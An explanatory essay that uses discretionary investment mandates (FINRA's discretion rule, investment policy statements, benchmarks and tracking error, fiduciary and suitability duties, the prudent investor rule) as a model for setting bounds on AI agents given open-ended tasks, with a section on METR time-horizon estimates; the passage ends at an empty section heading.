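# Discretionary Investment Mandates as a Model for Bounding the Discretion of AI Agents

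## What is a discretionary investment mandate, and why compare AI agents with one?

A discretionary investment mandate gives a professional manager written authority to buy and sell investments for a client without asking first, within objectives and limits that the two have agreed. Pension funds, other institutions and wealthy families use such mandates, and automated services known as robo-advisers now sell something similar to people with far less money. AI agents, meaning software built on AI models that takes actions on someone's behalf, raise the problem that mandates exist to solve, which is how to let somebody else pursue a goal for you without either supervising every action or giving them unlimited authority.

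Suppose a woman sells the family business for $1,000,000 and hires a manager to invest the money. They agree in writing that the money should outgrow inflation over ten years, that she cannot accept a loss beyond a certain size, and that the manager may hold shares and bonds but may not borrow to buy them. The manager later decides that a drug maker's shares look cheap and puts 1% of every account that follows the same strategy into them. That means buying $10,000 worth for her and $100,000 worth for a client whose account is ten times as large. She learns of the purchase when the quarterly report arrives.

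She did not choose the company, the amount or the day, and if the manager sells in June, she will learn of that afterwards too. She still decides what the money is for, what the manager may not do with it and whether to keep the manager. In law and economics, she is the principal and the manager, who acts on her behalf, is her agent. Discretion is the authority to choose an action without asking the principal first.

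Investment firms also offer two services that involve no discretion of this kind. In an execution-only service, the client picks the trade and the firm carries it out, so she would have had to notice the drug maker herself. In an advisory service, the firm recommends the purchase and waits for her answer. The same firm might make the same trade at the same price under any of these arrangements, but they differ in who makes the final decision and therefore in what the client has to supply. With an execution-only service, she needs enough knowledge to choose the trades. With an advisory service, she has to be reachable and willing to think about each proposal, and if she is on a long flight when the price moves, the advice goes out of date. A discretionary service requires neither, which is much of what she pays for, but she has to trust someone with choices she will see only afterwards.

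### Where discretion begins

Even a broker who only fills orders chooses something, even if only when to send an order to market. The law therefore has to distinguish this ordinary latitude from discretion in the legal sense. For US brokers, the distinction comes from *3260. Discretionary Accounts*, a conduct rule of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that regulates brokerage firms.

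The rule, as amended in May 2019, does not define discretion, but the threshold is implied by an exception. The rule does not apply when a customer orders the purchase or sale of "a definite amount of a specified security" and leaves the broker to choose only the time or the price. Discretion therefore begins once someone other than the client chooses the asset, the amount, or whether to buy or sell, and any one of these choices is enough. CertFuel's *Discretionary Accounts*, a study guide for the US securities exams, gives the threshold in almost the same words.

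"Buy me $10,000 of some drug maker" and "Sell something, I need $10,000 by Friday" are discretionary orders, because the broker chooses which security to trade. "Buy 500 shares of this drug maker today, whenever the price looks good" is not, because the customer has already chosen the security and the amount. Permission to choose the time and price expires at the end of the business day unless the customer signs and dates an instruction extending it, though FINRA lets institutional accounts leave certain orders open for longer.

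Whether the rule applies depends on the kind of choice the broker makes, not how hard it is. Executing a very large order over a whole day without moving the price against the client can take more skill than picking a stock, yet it falls outside the rule. This is probably because a client who has specified the asset, the amount and whether to buy or sell has already decided what she will own by evening, and the broker affects only the price. If the broker chooses any of those three things, the client may end up with a holding she never considered.

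### The document, the duties and the review

FINRA's requirements for firms that handle discretionary accounts are a small-scale model of a discretionary mandate. The customer must first authorise named individuals in writing to exercise discretion, and the firm must accept the account in writing. The firm may not make trades that are excessive in size or number given the customer's means and the type of account. A designated person must promptly approve each discretionary order in writing and frequently review all discretionary accounts to catch excessive trading.

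A full mandate has the same parts in more detail. A document, often an investment policy statement (IPS), records the client's objectives, risk tolerance, constraints and review procedure. Where the document leaves a choice open, the manager has legal duties, chiefly a fiduciary duty to act loyally and with care and a suitability duty to make only decisions that fit the client's circumstances. In a review, the client or a supervisor checks whether the manager acted within their authority, and can change the terms or end the relationship.

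None of these would do much alone. The FINRA rule gives no number for "excessive", and a single number would hardly work, since forty trades a month may be routine in one account and ruinous in a pensioner's. A supervisor applying the rule therefore needs a record of what the account is for, and needs to check the trades against it. If nobody reviews the trades, the document only records what the client hoped for. A reviewer who has no document can judge the trades only by their profit, and a manager can make a profit by taking risks the client had ruled out.

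The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut, because it exists only as the space that surrounding restrictions leave open. On this view, a mandate creates the manager's discretion by setting its limits, and a manager with no restrictions would merely hold someone else's money rather than have unlimited discretion.

### Open-ended delegation to an AI agent

Open-ended delegation means giving an agent a goal and letting it choose the steps. For example, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, asked models to design new tests of AI systems and had its own researchers judge whether the results were useful to them.

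Suppose an AI agent is told to put 200 specified questions to a model and report the share it gets right. The agent still has a few choices, such as the order of the questions or what to do when a connection drops, but these resemble a broker's latitude over the time and price of a trade. Whoever set the task has already decided what the agent will report. By contrast, an agent told to design a useful evaluation has to decide what is worth measuring, which tasks would measure it, what counts as a pass and when the evaluation is finished. Two good researchers given the same brief would return different evaluations, and there is no answer key to check either against.

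The boundary is not sharp. "Write a program that passes these tests" also leaves the steps to the AI agent, but the tests specify the product so tightly that the person asking may not care which steps it takes, provided it passes them honestly and doesn't break anything. In practice, a delegation is more open-ended when it leaves more choices that the principal would care about if she saw them.

The kinds of investment service have rough counterparts in the use of AI agents. Giving an agent a specified task is close to execution-only service. An agent that drafts an email or a purchase and waits for the person to approve it offers something like advisory service, with the same drawback that the person has to be present and keep paying attention. Open-ended delegation corresponds to discretionary service.

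### Why the question is pressing now

AI agents can now get through pieces of work long enough for approval of every step to become impractical. The usual yardstick is METR's time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task in a suite, and then fit a logistic curve to each AI agent's successes and failures. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

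P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the AI agent succeeds half the time. The horizon is a length of human work. It is not how long the software runs, which may be much shorter.

In November 2026, METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure had been about an hour in March 2025. It now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. A news article, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relays a slightly higher figure of about a human work week for the longest tasks. Estimates from earlier in the year are consistent with this growth, though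 they come from an older set of tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours on the second estimate.

The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the earlier analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long human experts need. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. A steady doubling time also doesn't necessarily mean that ability grows steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the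 estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from three-minute tasks to half-hour tasks is much easier for AI than going from half-hour tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

For delegation, the larger reservation is about the kind of task in the suite. Tasks with checkable answers are near the specified end of the range, and the same models do worse on open-ended work. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, models are improving at designing evaluations. METR rated newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. There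 are few of these judgment tasks, so the pace of improvement is hard to estimate. The research group Epoch AI found a similar shortfall when it tried six models on its own real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of capability, met the standard it sets for employees.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that extrapolations from METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do in real research. Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google. These horizons are short partly because of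 the 80% threshold, since requiring a higher success rate always shortens the horizon. But according to Newsroom America, OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on the work its employees give them than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite.

If Naam is right, people cannot yet leave AI agents alone with days of messy work and expect good results, which is a reason to be careful about how much to delegate. The question of bounds still needs attention now, because the internal data come from companies that are already delegating, and an agent that often misjudges open-ended tasks needs firmer limits than one that seldom does. The older remedy of having the agent ask first does not scale well. Work that would take a person three days contains a great many small decisions, and a principal who had to approve each one would gain little by delegating.

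Investors faced this problem long before they could delegate to software. A client cannot specify the right trades in advance, because they depend on future prices and events, and if she had to approve each one, she would lose most of what she pays the manager for. Investors settled on the mandate as a compromise, and in 2026 researchers began to apply it literally by running AI agents under investment policy statements.

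Resemblance alone is weak evidence that the compromise will transfer. Mandates may restrain human managers for reasons that have little to do with the text of the mandate. For example, a manager has a career to lose, and a portfolio of listed shares has a market price at the end of every trading day, whereas a newly designed evaluation has no such price. The compromise carries over only so far as the features that made it work are also present for AI agents. Testing this requires evidence on what has kept human managers within bounds, including cases where nothing did, and then a search for the same features, or decent substitutes, where the agent is software. A missing feature weakens the case for transferring only the parts of the mandate that depended on it. A list of forbidden actions might transfer to an AI agent almost unchanged, even if quarterly review turns out to have worked only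 because the portfolio had a market price.

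## What does a mandate say?

An institution usually sets out its mandate in two documents, the IPS and a management agreement that turns the relevant parts of the IPS into a contract with a particular manager. A pension fund that employs ten managers has one IPS and ten agreements. The CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, provides sample clauses for a fictional client in its guidance *Elements of an Investment Policy Statement for Institutional Investors* (2010). The client writes a benchmark for judging the manager into each management agreement, and each manager accepts the IPS in writing.

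The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Management Mandate for the Government Pension Fund Norway*, which dates from 2010 and has changed since, is a good example of the limits real mandates set. The state-owned manager Folketrygdfondet runs the fund, which invests state savings in Norway and its Nordic neighbours. Folketrygdfondet's board issues a further mandate, *Investeringsmandat Statens pensjonsfond Norge (SPN)* (2025), to its chief executive, which reproduces the Ministry's text and adds detail. The board is therefore both the Ministry's agent and the chief executive's principal.

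### What the client wants and can bear

The purpose comes first because most of the other clauses depend on it. In the CFA Institute's companion guide, *Elements of an Investment Policy Statement for Individual Investors* (2010), one sample client wants to supplement his earnings now and pay for his retirement later. The return objective expresses such a purpose as a number. Another sample client needs to earn 4% a year above inflation to retire on time, and a sample foundation needs to earn 5% above inflation, measured over rolling 12-quarter periods, to keep spending without shrinking.

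The Norwegian Ministry asks for the highest possible return over time, after costs, within the limits it has set, but it gives no target figure. A manager with a 4% target has no need to take more risk once the portfolio is on course to meet it, but a manager asked for as much as possible never reaches that point. The Ministry therefore has to express its entire attitude to risk through the limits.

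To establish a private client's risk tolerance, the CFA Institute suggests considering her future expenses and asking how much she could stand to lose. One sample couple cannot tolerate losing more than 33% in any 12 months, and their adviser must act to limit further losses once losses reach that level. This doesn't guarantee that they will lose no more than 33%, since prices can fall further before the adviser acts. A client's loss tolerance can also help set other limits in the mandate. Suppose the business owner from the previous section, with her $1,000,000, could stand a loss of 35%. If share prices halved while bonds held their value, a portfolio with 70% in equities would lose 35%, which gives her a reason to cap equities at 70%.

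The horizon clause sets how long the manager has before the client judges the results. The sample clients receive reports every month or quarter but evaluate performance over 8 or 12 quarters, and over five years for property and private companies. Liquidity clauses cover cash the client will need sooner. A sample college that pays out up to 7% of its endowment each year keeps at least 10% in assets it can sell quickly without a loss. Tax and legal clauses are often short. One family's states a preference for growth in taxable accounts and income in retirement accounts, and a foundation's only names the statute that governs it.

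Clients can also exclude investments for personal reasons. A sample Catholic client rules out companies whose products conflict with the Church's teaching, and her adviser has to check the portfolio monthly and sell any offending holding immediately. The Norwegian Ministry bars companies that fail the state's ethical guidelines, and it also removes them from the benchmark so that Folketrygdfondet doesn't get credit or blame for the effects of the Ministry's decision.

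### What the manager may hold

The Ministry allows Folketrygdfondet to invest in Nordic listed shares, tradable Nordic bonds, money market instruments, and derivatives linked to these assets. Folketrygdfondet may also buy shares in an unlisted company whose board has said it intends to list. Before using a new kind of instrument, it must make sure it can monitor and control the risks. It may borrow to run the portfolio more efficiently, but not to increase the fund's exposure to risky assets.

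A concentration limit can cap how much of a company the investor owns or how much of the portfolio is invested in one company, and the two are easy to confuse. Under the first kind, Folketrygdfondet may own up to 15% of any one Norwegian company and up to 5% of a Danish, Finnish or Swedish one. A private client has no prospect of owning 15% of a listed company, and cares instead about how much of her money depends on it. The business owner lets her manager put at most 5% of her portfolio into a single company.

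Neither mandate lists securities to buy, because the right trades depend on future prices and the client seldom knows enough to choose them. In *The Government Pension Fund 2025* (2025), the Norwegian Ministry says that parliament endorses the decisions that matter most to risk and return, while managers make operational decisions close to the markets.

The client gives up less control under this division than it might seem. CalPERS, California's pension fund for public employees and the largest public pension fund in the US, stated in its *Total Fund Investment Policy* (2024) that asset allocation typically accounts for over 90% of the variation in a large, diversified fund's returns. The figure describes variation over time, much of which comes from movements in the market as a whole, so it doesn't prove that choosing securities is unimportant. It does mean that a client who fixes the split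 between shares and bonds has largely determined how much the portfolio's returns will fluctuate.

A written policy also helps protect the client from herself. The CFA Institute considers this perhaps the most important use of an IPS, because during a market panic the client and manager can follow a course they chose when they were calm.

### Benchmark and tracking error

A benchmark is the index or reference portfolio that the client measures the manager's results and risks against. The Norwegian fund's benchmark is 60% equities and 40% bonds, and most of the equity part is the main index of the Oslo stock exchange. In a sense, the benchmark does name securities, because an index is a list of them. But the index provider maintains that list, and the manager may depart from it.

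Tracking error measures how far the manager departs. It is the standard deviation of the difference between the portfolio's return and the benchmark's:

TE = σ(*R*<sub>P</sub> − *R*<sub>B</sub>)

To calculate tracking error from monthly data, an analyst subtracts the benchmark's return from the portfolio's for each month, takes the standard deviation of the differences, and multiplies by √12 to annualize the result. If the differences are roughly normal and average zero, a portfolio with a tracking error of 4% will finish within four percentage points of the benchmark in about two years out of three.

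Tracking error measures how much the gap between a portfolio's return and its benchmark's return varies, not how large the gap is on average. A manager who trails the benchmark by exactly 0.2 points every month has a tracking error of zero, but leaves the client about 2.4 points behind the benchmark each year. A low tracking error also doesn't protect the client from a crash, because a portfolio that copies its benchmark perfectly will fall with it.

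Suppose the business owner also chooses a benchmark of 60% equities and 40% bonds, and caps tracking error at 4%. Her manager holds both asset classes through index funds, with a share *w* of the portfolio in equities. If *E* is the return on equities and *B* the return on bonds, then

portfolio return = *wE* + (1 − *w*)*B*

benchmark return = 0.6*E* + 0.4*B*

difference = (*w* − 0.6)(*E* − *B*)

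The difference depends only on how far the equity share is from 60% and on how equities do relative to bonds. If the equity-minus-bond return has a volatility of 16% a year,

TE = |*w* − 0.6| × 16%

A 4% cap therefore lets the equity share move by 4/16, or 25 percentage points, in either direction. The manager could hold anywhere from 35% to 85% in equities, a much wider range than a client might guess from a 4% cap.

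Her mandate also has an equity band of 50% to 70%, which binds first because the tracking error at either edge is only 10% × 16% = 1.6%. The band also binds first for the Norwegian fund, Folketrygdfondet, which has the same equity band and a tracking-error figure of three points. On the 16% assumption, three points would allow its equity share to move almost 19 points, but the band limits the move to ten.

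The cap still matters because the manager can also depart from the benchmark by choosing particular shares and bonds. If the risk from those choices is uncorrelated with the risk from the asset mix, the variances add. A manager at 70% equities, whose asset mix contributes 1.6%, can then take up to √(4² − 1.6²), or about 3.7%, from choosing securities before reaching the 4% cap. Roughly speaking, the cap mostly limits which securities the manager picks, since the band already limits how much the manager can hold in shares.

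The Norwegian limit applies to expected tracking error, which comes from a model of future returns. The Ministry must approve the method, because a manager who chose the model could choose one that understates the portfolio's risk. The Ministry also requires Folketrygdfondet to set extra limits for risks that, in its experience, tracking error captures poorly. These include a minimum overlap with the benchmark and limits on credit and liquidity risk.

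### Three trades

The business owner's manager now considers three trades, each starting from a portfolio that matches the benchmark. The third is a $40,000 purchase of shares in the listed company that bought her family business, paid for by selling other shares. The calculation assumes that the difference between this company's return and the equity market's has a standard deviation of 30% a year.

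| Proposed trade | Equities afterwards | Tracking error | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move $50,000 from bonds to a share index fund | 65% | 5% × 16% = 0.8% | Yes |
| Move $150,000 from bonds to a share index fund | 75% | 15% × 16% = 2.4% | No, above the 70% band |
| Buy $40,000 of shares in the company that bought her business | 60% | 4% × 30% = 1.2% | Yes |

Moving $50,000 into shares is an ordinary use of the manager's discretion, and it probably suits the client, who has a ten-year horizon. Moving $150,000 would use little more than half of the tracking-error allowance, but it would put equities outside their permitted band. The manager may not make that trade, however cheap shares look, but may ask for the band to be changed.

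The purchase of the buyer's shares passes every test, because the company is listed, the holding is below 5% of the portfolio and the proportion held in equities doesn't change. But suppose she also earns most of her income as a consultant to the company. If it failed, she would lose that income and $40,000 of her savings in the same week. A manager who knew this should not buy the shares, and the suitability duty exists for such cases.

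She could add an exclusion. Willis Towers Watson's *How to set objectives when delegating investment management* (2019), a guide from a consultancy that runs delegated portfolios, suggests that a pension plan might restrict investment in its own sponsor's industry for much the same reason. An exclusion would deal with the risk she has thought of, but her main customer might still be a supplier to the same company, or her house might be in a town that depends on it, and no drafter will anticipate every such risk.

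### Reporting and amendment

Folketrygdfondet publishes quarterly and annual reports on its returns, costs, strategy and use of its limits, and meets the Ministry at least once a quarter. If it changes how it calculates return or risk, it must explain why and include figures calculated the old way in the next four reports, which makes it harder to improve a result by changing the method.

For a similar reason, only the principal can amend the mandate. A manager who could change the benchmark could make a bad year look like a good one. In the CFA Institute's samples, the adviser proposes changes and the client approves them. The Norwegian Ministry makes the decision itself, after taking advice from Folketrygdfondet and letting it comment on significant changes, and gives it time to adjust the portfolio.

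The client and the manager don't always agree on the limit. Norway's much larger Government Pension Fund Global, which invests abroad, had a tracking-error limit of 1.5 points from 1998, which fell to one point after the financial crisis. According to the Norwegian Government's *Framework for the management of the Government Pension Fund Global*, the central bank, which manages the fund, then recommended raising it to two. The pensions magazine IPE reports that the limit rose only to 1.25 points in 2016 and stayed there for the next nine years.

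### Hard limits and soft targets

A manager may never cross a hard limit, but may miss a soft target if it reports and justifies the miss. A hard limit on which assets the manager may buy is easy to obey, because the manager can avoid buying anything else. A hard limit on weights is more difficult, because price changes alter the weights even when the manager doesn't trade. If share prices fall by a third while bonds hold their value, a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds becomes 50/50. If share prices fall by 40%, shares make up about 47%, and the business owner's portfolio is outside its band although nobody has traded. This is called a passive breach, while a breach caused by the manager's own trade is called an active breach.

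Clients differ in what they then require. One of the CFA Institute's sample institutions gives its investment chief two business days to bring the allocation back to the inner half of the permitted range. Under that rule, the business owner's manager would have to buy about $58,000 of shares during the crash to bring equities up to at least 55%. The purchase might turn out well, since shares have just fallen. But she would have to pay that week's trading costs, however high, and neither she nor the manager could decide to wait.

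The Norwegian Ministry sets no deadline for returning within the limits, but Folketrygdfondet must promptly work out how to do so in an "appropriate and cost-effective manner". It must also tell the Ministry of any material breach. The Ministry has written some exceptions in advance. For example, Folketrygdfondet may keep a share that stops being listed for reasons outside its control, so it doesn't have to sell when there may be few buyers. The Ministry can permit other exceptions in special circumstances.

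The label on a bound can be misleading. CalPERS's *Public Employees' Retirement Fund Investment Policy* (2026) sets an "Active Risk Limit" of four percentage points, but staff who exceed it must notify the investment committee, explain the cause and discuss possible responses, which makes it a soft target in the terms used here. CalPERS has a good reason to be lenient, because it holds many private assets whose valuations arrive late. When public markets fall, the private share of the fund therefore appears to grow, and measured risk can rise for a while without any action by staff. Selling assets in response might mean paying to correct a temporary distortion in the figures. CalPERS is somewhat stricter about borrowing, which it caps at 20% of the fund's net value. If a market dislocation pushes borrowing over the cap, staff have 90 days to produce a plan for moving back towards it.

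A hard cap on tracking error becomes expensive when markets turn volatile. Suppose a client has the 4% cap but no equity band, and the manager holds 80% in equities against a benchmark of 60%, which gives a tracking error of 3.2%. If the volatility of equities relative to bonds doubles to 32%, the tracking error rises to 6.4%, and the manager must sell $75,000 of equities for every $1,000,000 in the portfolio to get back to the cap. Many other managers with similar caps may be selling at the same time.

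A fixed return target can instead push a manager to take more risk. Willis Towers Watson describes a manager whose contract requires a return three percentage points a year above the growth of a pension plan's liabilities. After markets rise and assets become expensive, the existing portfolio is expected to beat that growth by only 2.6 points. If equities are likely to beat bonds by four points a year, the manager must move another 10% of the portfolio into equities to make up the missing 0.4 points, just after equities have become expensive. The consultancy prefers a "journey plan", in which the client sets a path for risk and return over time, with triggers for reducing risk as the pension plan's funding improves. It has a commercial interest in clients delegating more, but its arithmetic is sound.

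Soft targets avoid these forced trades, but the client has to read each explanation and decide whether to believe it, often in a bad market when the manager knows more than she does. If she accepts every excuse, the target no longer restrains the manager.

### Narrow and broad mandates

A narrow mandate might require a manager to hold only large US companies and keep tracking error below 1%. The client has already chosen the asset class and most of the risk, so the manager can make only small adjustments to which companies are held. A broad mandate might set a target return of 4% a year above inflation over ten years and allow any listed assets but no borrowing, which leaves the manager to decide whether to own shares at all.

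CalPERS uses an extremely narrow mandate for its Terminated Agency Pool, which pays pensions to people whose former employers have left the system and no longer contribute. The pool's main segment may hold only cash and two kinds of US Treasury security, because it is meant to match a forecast series of payments. A client who can specify a goal this precisely has little discretion left to delegate.

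CalPERS has moved towards a broad mandate for its main fund. Until July 2026 it set a target and range for each asset class and had 11 benchmarks, according to the trade article *CalPERS board ponders the risks of TPA*. Now the investment committee sets the active risk limit and one reference portfolio of 75% global shares and 25% US Treasury bonds. Staff choose the asset classes and how much to invest in each. The older arrangement made each part easy to check, but it encouraged staff to fill the allocation for each asset class rather than ask whether an investment improved the fund as a whole.

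The mandates differ considerably in how much room they give the manager. The table applies the 16% volatility from the worked example to each mandate and assumes that the manager departs from the benchmark only by changing the split between equities and bonds.

| Mandate | Equities in benchmark | Tracking-error figure | Equity range it would permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's global fund | 70% | 1.25 points | 62% to 78% |
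| Government Pension Fund Norway | 60% | 3 points | 41% to 79%, before the 50–70% band |
| The business owner | 60% | 4 points | 35% to 85%, before the 50–70% band |
| CalPERS main fund | 75% | 4 points | 50% to 100% |

CalPERS keeps some control by limiting the size of individual decisions. A managing investment director can commit up to $1.25 billion to a private equity fund, a deputy chief investment officer $2 billion and the chief investment officer $3 billion. Commitments above $3 billion need the committee's approval, so the ask-first rule returns only for the few decisions big enough to justify the committee's time.

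Broad mandates are harder to judge. The CFA Institute's sample institution requires, among other things, that a benchmark be investable, meaning that the client could have bought it instead of hiring the manager. A US share index is investable, but "inflation plus 4%" is not, since no ordinary portfolio reliably delivers it. A manager who loses 5% in a year when most markets fall by 20% has missed that target badly but may have done excellent work. CalPERS avoids this problem by using its reference portfolio, a mix of shares and Treasuries, as the benchmark. The committee could buy that mix cheaply, so it can check whether the staff's choices earned more after costs. Even so, CalPERS expects large gaps between the fund's returns and the benchmark's over short periods, and it may take years to tell whether staff used their freedom well.

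## What duties govern the choices a mandate leaves open?

The business owner's mandate allowed her manager to buy $40,000 of shares in the company that pays her consulting fees, and more drafting would not have closed every such gap. A mandate with a separate clause for every combination of just 20 yes-or-no facts about the client and the markets would have more than a million of them. Some facts that turn out to matter will not have occurred to either side. Others, such as whether the manager honestly believed a share was cheap, are hard to prove in court, so a clause that depends on them is hard to enforce.

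Economists call an agreement with gaps like these an incomplete contract, and the law fills many of the gaps with fiduciary duties. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2017), in *The Prudent Investor Rule and Market Risk*, explain how this works for a trust, in which a trustee holds and manages property for beneficiaries. When something happens that the trust document doesn't cover, a court works out what the parties would have agreed to if they had anticipated it, and can hold the trustee liable for acting differently. A trustee who knows this has a reason to work out those terms before acting.

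### Loyalty and care

Under US federal law, investment advisers, including most discretionary managers, owe each client a duty of loyalty and a duty of care. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2019) explained both in a formal interpretation of the Investment Advisers Act. Together they require the adviser to "adopt the principal's goals, objectives, or ends", a much broader duty than staying within a list of limits.

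Loyalty means managers may not put their own interests ahead of the client's. They must either eliminate a conflict of interest or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent. The SEC cites a case against an adviser who placed trades through one master account, then allocated the profitable ones to himself and the unprofitable ones to his clients. Every security he bought might have been on the clients' permitted lists, so checking a client's account against its limits might not have exposed the disloyalty, which lay in how he divided the trades.

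The duty of care covers choosing investments, executing trades and monitoring the account afterwards. It doesn't require the manager to buy whatever is cheapest. A private equity fund with high fees may be right for an experienced client who can tolerate the risk, if it gives her something useful that the rest of her portfolio lacks. The SEC doesn't always have to prove bad intent, because simple negligence is enough to violate one of the Act's main provisions.

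The client and the manager can shape these duties by agreement, for example by settling how often the manager will review the account, but they can't remove them. A clause stating that the manager is not a fiduciary, or waiving all conflicts of interest in advance, is inconsistent with the Act however sophisticated the client is. To explain why, the SEC quotes the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that publishes summaries of US law. A person can examine the risk of a particular transaction before consenting to it, but can't foresee how an agent might exploit a sweeping release. The client needs the duties for much the same reason, since she can't foresee every choice the manager will make.

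Some commenters on the SEC's draft wanted the agency to turn the duties into detailed rules. The SEC refused because it wanted a standard flexible enough for all advisers, from planners who charge once for a single financial plan to managers who run large portfolios for years. Because the standard is flexible, a manager can't always know in advance whether a decision will meet it.

### Does the investment fit the client?

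The suitability duty makes part of this standard more concrete. Article 25(2) of MiFID II, the EU's main directive on investment services, requires firms that give advice or manage portfolios to learn about the client's knowledge and experience, her finances and her objectives. The details are in Article 54 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2017). For each trade a manager makes, the firm must have a reasonable basis for concluding that:

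- the trade meets the client's objectives and matches her risk tolerance;
- she could bear any related losses financially;
- she has the experience and knowledge to understand the risks of the trade or of the way the firm manages her portfolio.

A client's tolerance for risk can differ greatly from her capacity for loss. Suppose a client with $1,000,000 enjoys taking risks but needs $800,000 in two years to pay for a house. If she holds 70% in equities and share prices halve, she is left with $650,000. She may stay calm, but she can't buy the house, so the portfolio doesn't suit her.

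Article 54 requires the firm to ask, where relevant, about the source and extent of a client's regular income, her assets and her financial commitments. The business owner's answer about income should reveal the consultancy, and with it the reason not to make the $40,000 trade.

A firm may rely on what its client reports unless it knows, or ought to know, that the information is manifestly out of date, inaccurate or incomplete. It must also ask questions the client is likely to understand, check the answers for obvious inaccuracies and, if the relationship is ongoing, keep the information up to date. A 2021 amendment added sustainability preferences to the objectives the firm must consider. US advisers have a comparable duty to private clients. According to the SEC, events such as retirement, a change in marital status or a new tax law could oblige an adviser to ask again.

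If the firm can't obtain the necessary information, Article 54 bars it from recommending any service or investment. A separate paragraph bars it from recommending or making a trade when nothing available is suitable. The ban on recommendations doesn't mention trades by a manager who already has discretion, but every such trade still needs a reasonable basis, and the missing information may be needed to establish one. Swiss law is more permissive. Kurz, Magg and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* that a Swiss firm in this position must instead warn the client that it cannot assess suitability.

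Institutions get less of this protection. In the EU, a firm may assume that a professional client has the necessary knowledge and experience. In the US, the SEC treats an institution's mandate as the main guide to the client's objectives. A manager hired to run a pension fund's investment-grade bonds has to understand the fund's objectives for those bonds, but not for the rest of its money, and generally has no duty to update those objectives unless the contract creates one. This is reasonable, since the fund has its own staff and may employ ten managers, none of whom sees the whole portfolio. But an institution can therefore rely less on the manager to notice what the mandate left out.

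The duty also applies to how an investment is used, rather than to what it is called. According to the SEC, a derivative that hedges interest-rate risk may be in a cautious client's best interest, while a purely speculative derivative may not be. The same client might reasonably own a share outright but not buy it with borrowed money. A list of approved investments can't easily make such distinctions, as nearly three centuries of trust law showed.

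### From permitted lists to prudence

After the South Sea Bubble burst in 1720 and ruined many investors in a British trading company, the English Court of Chancery settled on a list of investments that it presumed to be proper for trustees. Legislatures in England and across the United States later enacted similar "legal lists", which tended to favour government bonds and first mortgages and to exclude shares. A trustee who followed the list was fairly safe, and a judge could check compliance without knowing much about the trust.

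In *Harvard College v. Amory* (1830), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court refused to hold two trustees liable for losses on shares in manufacturing and insurance companies. Harvard, which was due to receive part of what remained in the trust, had wanted the trustees to make good the loss. The court told trustees to follow the example of "men of prudence, discretion and intelligence" managing their own long-term savings, and to weigh the likely income against the likely safety of the capital. It added that no investment is entirely safe, including government debt.

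This replaced a rule, which settles what is allowed before anyone acts, with a standard, which leaves much of that question to whoever reviews the decision. Most states kept their lists until the mid-twentieth century, when the American Bankers Association sponsored a model statute based on *Amory*. By then, however, judges were turning the standard back into rules by generalizing from particular cases, and whole categories of investment became "speculative" and therefore imprudent. In 1959 the American Law Institute still considered it presumptively improper for a trustee to buy shares in a company without regular earnings and dividends.

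Courts that reviewed decisions afterwards also risked judging them with hindsight. In a New Jersey case of 1931, a man had died in August 1929, and his executors had not sold his shares in time to avoid the crash two months later. The judge wrote that it had been common knowledge that a crash was "almost sure to occur", and thought the loss should count against the executors' pay. But share prices would hardly have been so high in August if so many people had known this.

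Courts made things worse by judging each investment on its own. Suppose a trustee can put $1,000,000 into one company or spread it equally over 20, and each company has an independent 10% chance of failing completely. With one company, there is a 10% chance of losing everything. With 20, the chance of losing even 30% is about 1%, but the chance that at least one company fails is

1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 88%

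The second trustee has protected the beneficiaries far better, but is almost nine times as likely to have a failed investment to explain in court. Buying government bonds avoided this problem but left the trust exposed to inflation.

The Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a 1994 model statute, addressed both faults. It requires courts to judge each investment as part of the whole portfolio and of a strategy with "risk and return objectives reasonably suited to the trust". Trustees must diversify unless special circumstances make it better not to. Texas's version, the Texas Property Code's *Uniform Prudent Investor Act* (2003), directs courts to judge compliance by the circumstances at the time of the decision "and not by hindsight". A trustee can therefore lose money without being liable if the process was sound, and can be liable for taking too little risk as well as too much. By 2006, every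 state had adopted the Act or something similar.

In practice, the IPS gives trustees firmer guidance than this open standard, which could leave them guessing. Banks and other professional trustees normally write an IPS for each trust, setting a risk tolerance and a target range for each kind of asset. The US regulator of national banks warned in 2001 that failing to create one "invites a presumption of imprudent conduct". So although the law stopped prescribing portfolios, it put pressure on trustees to write their own plan and follow it.

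### Wide powers and later review

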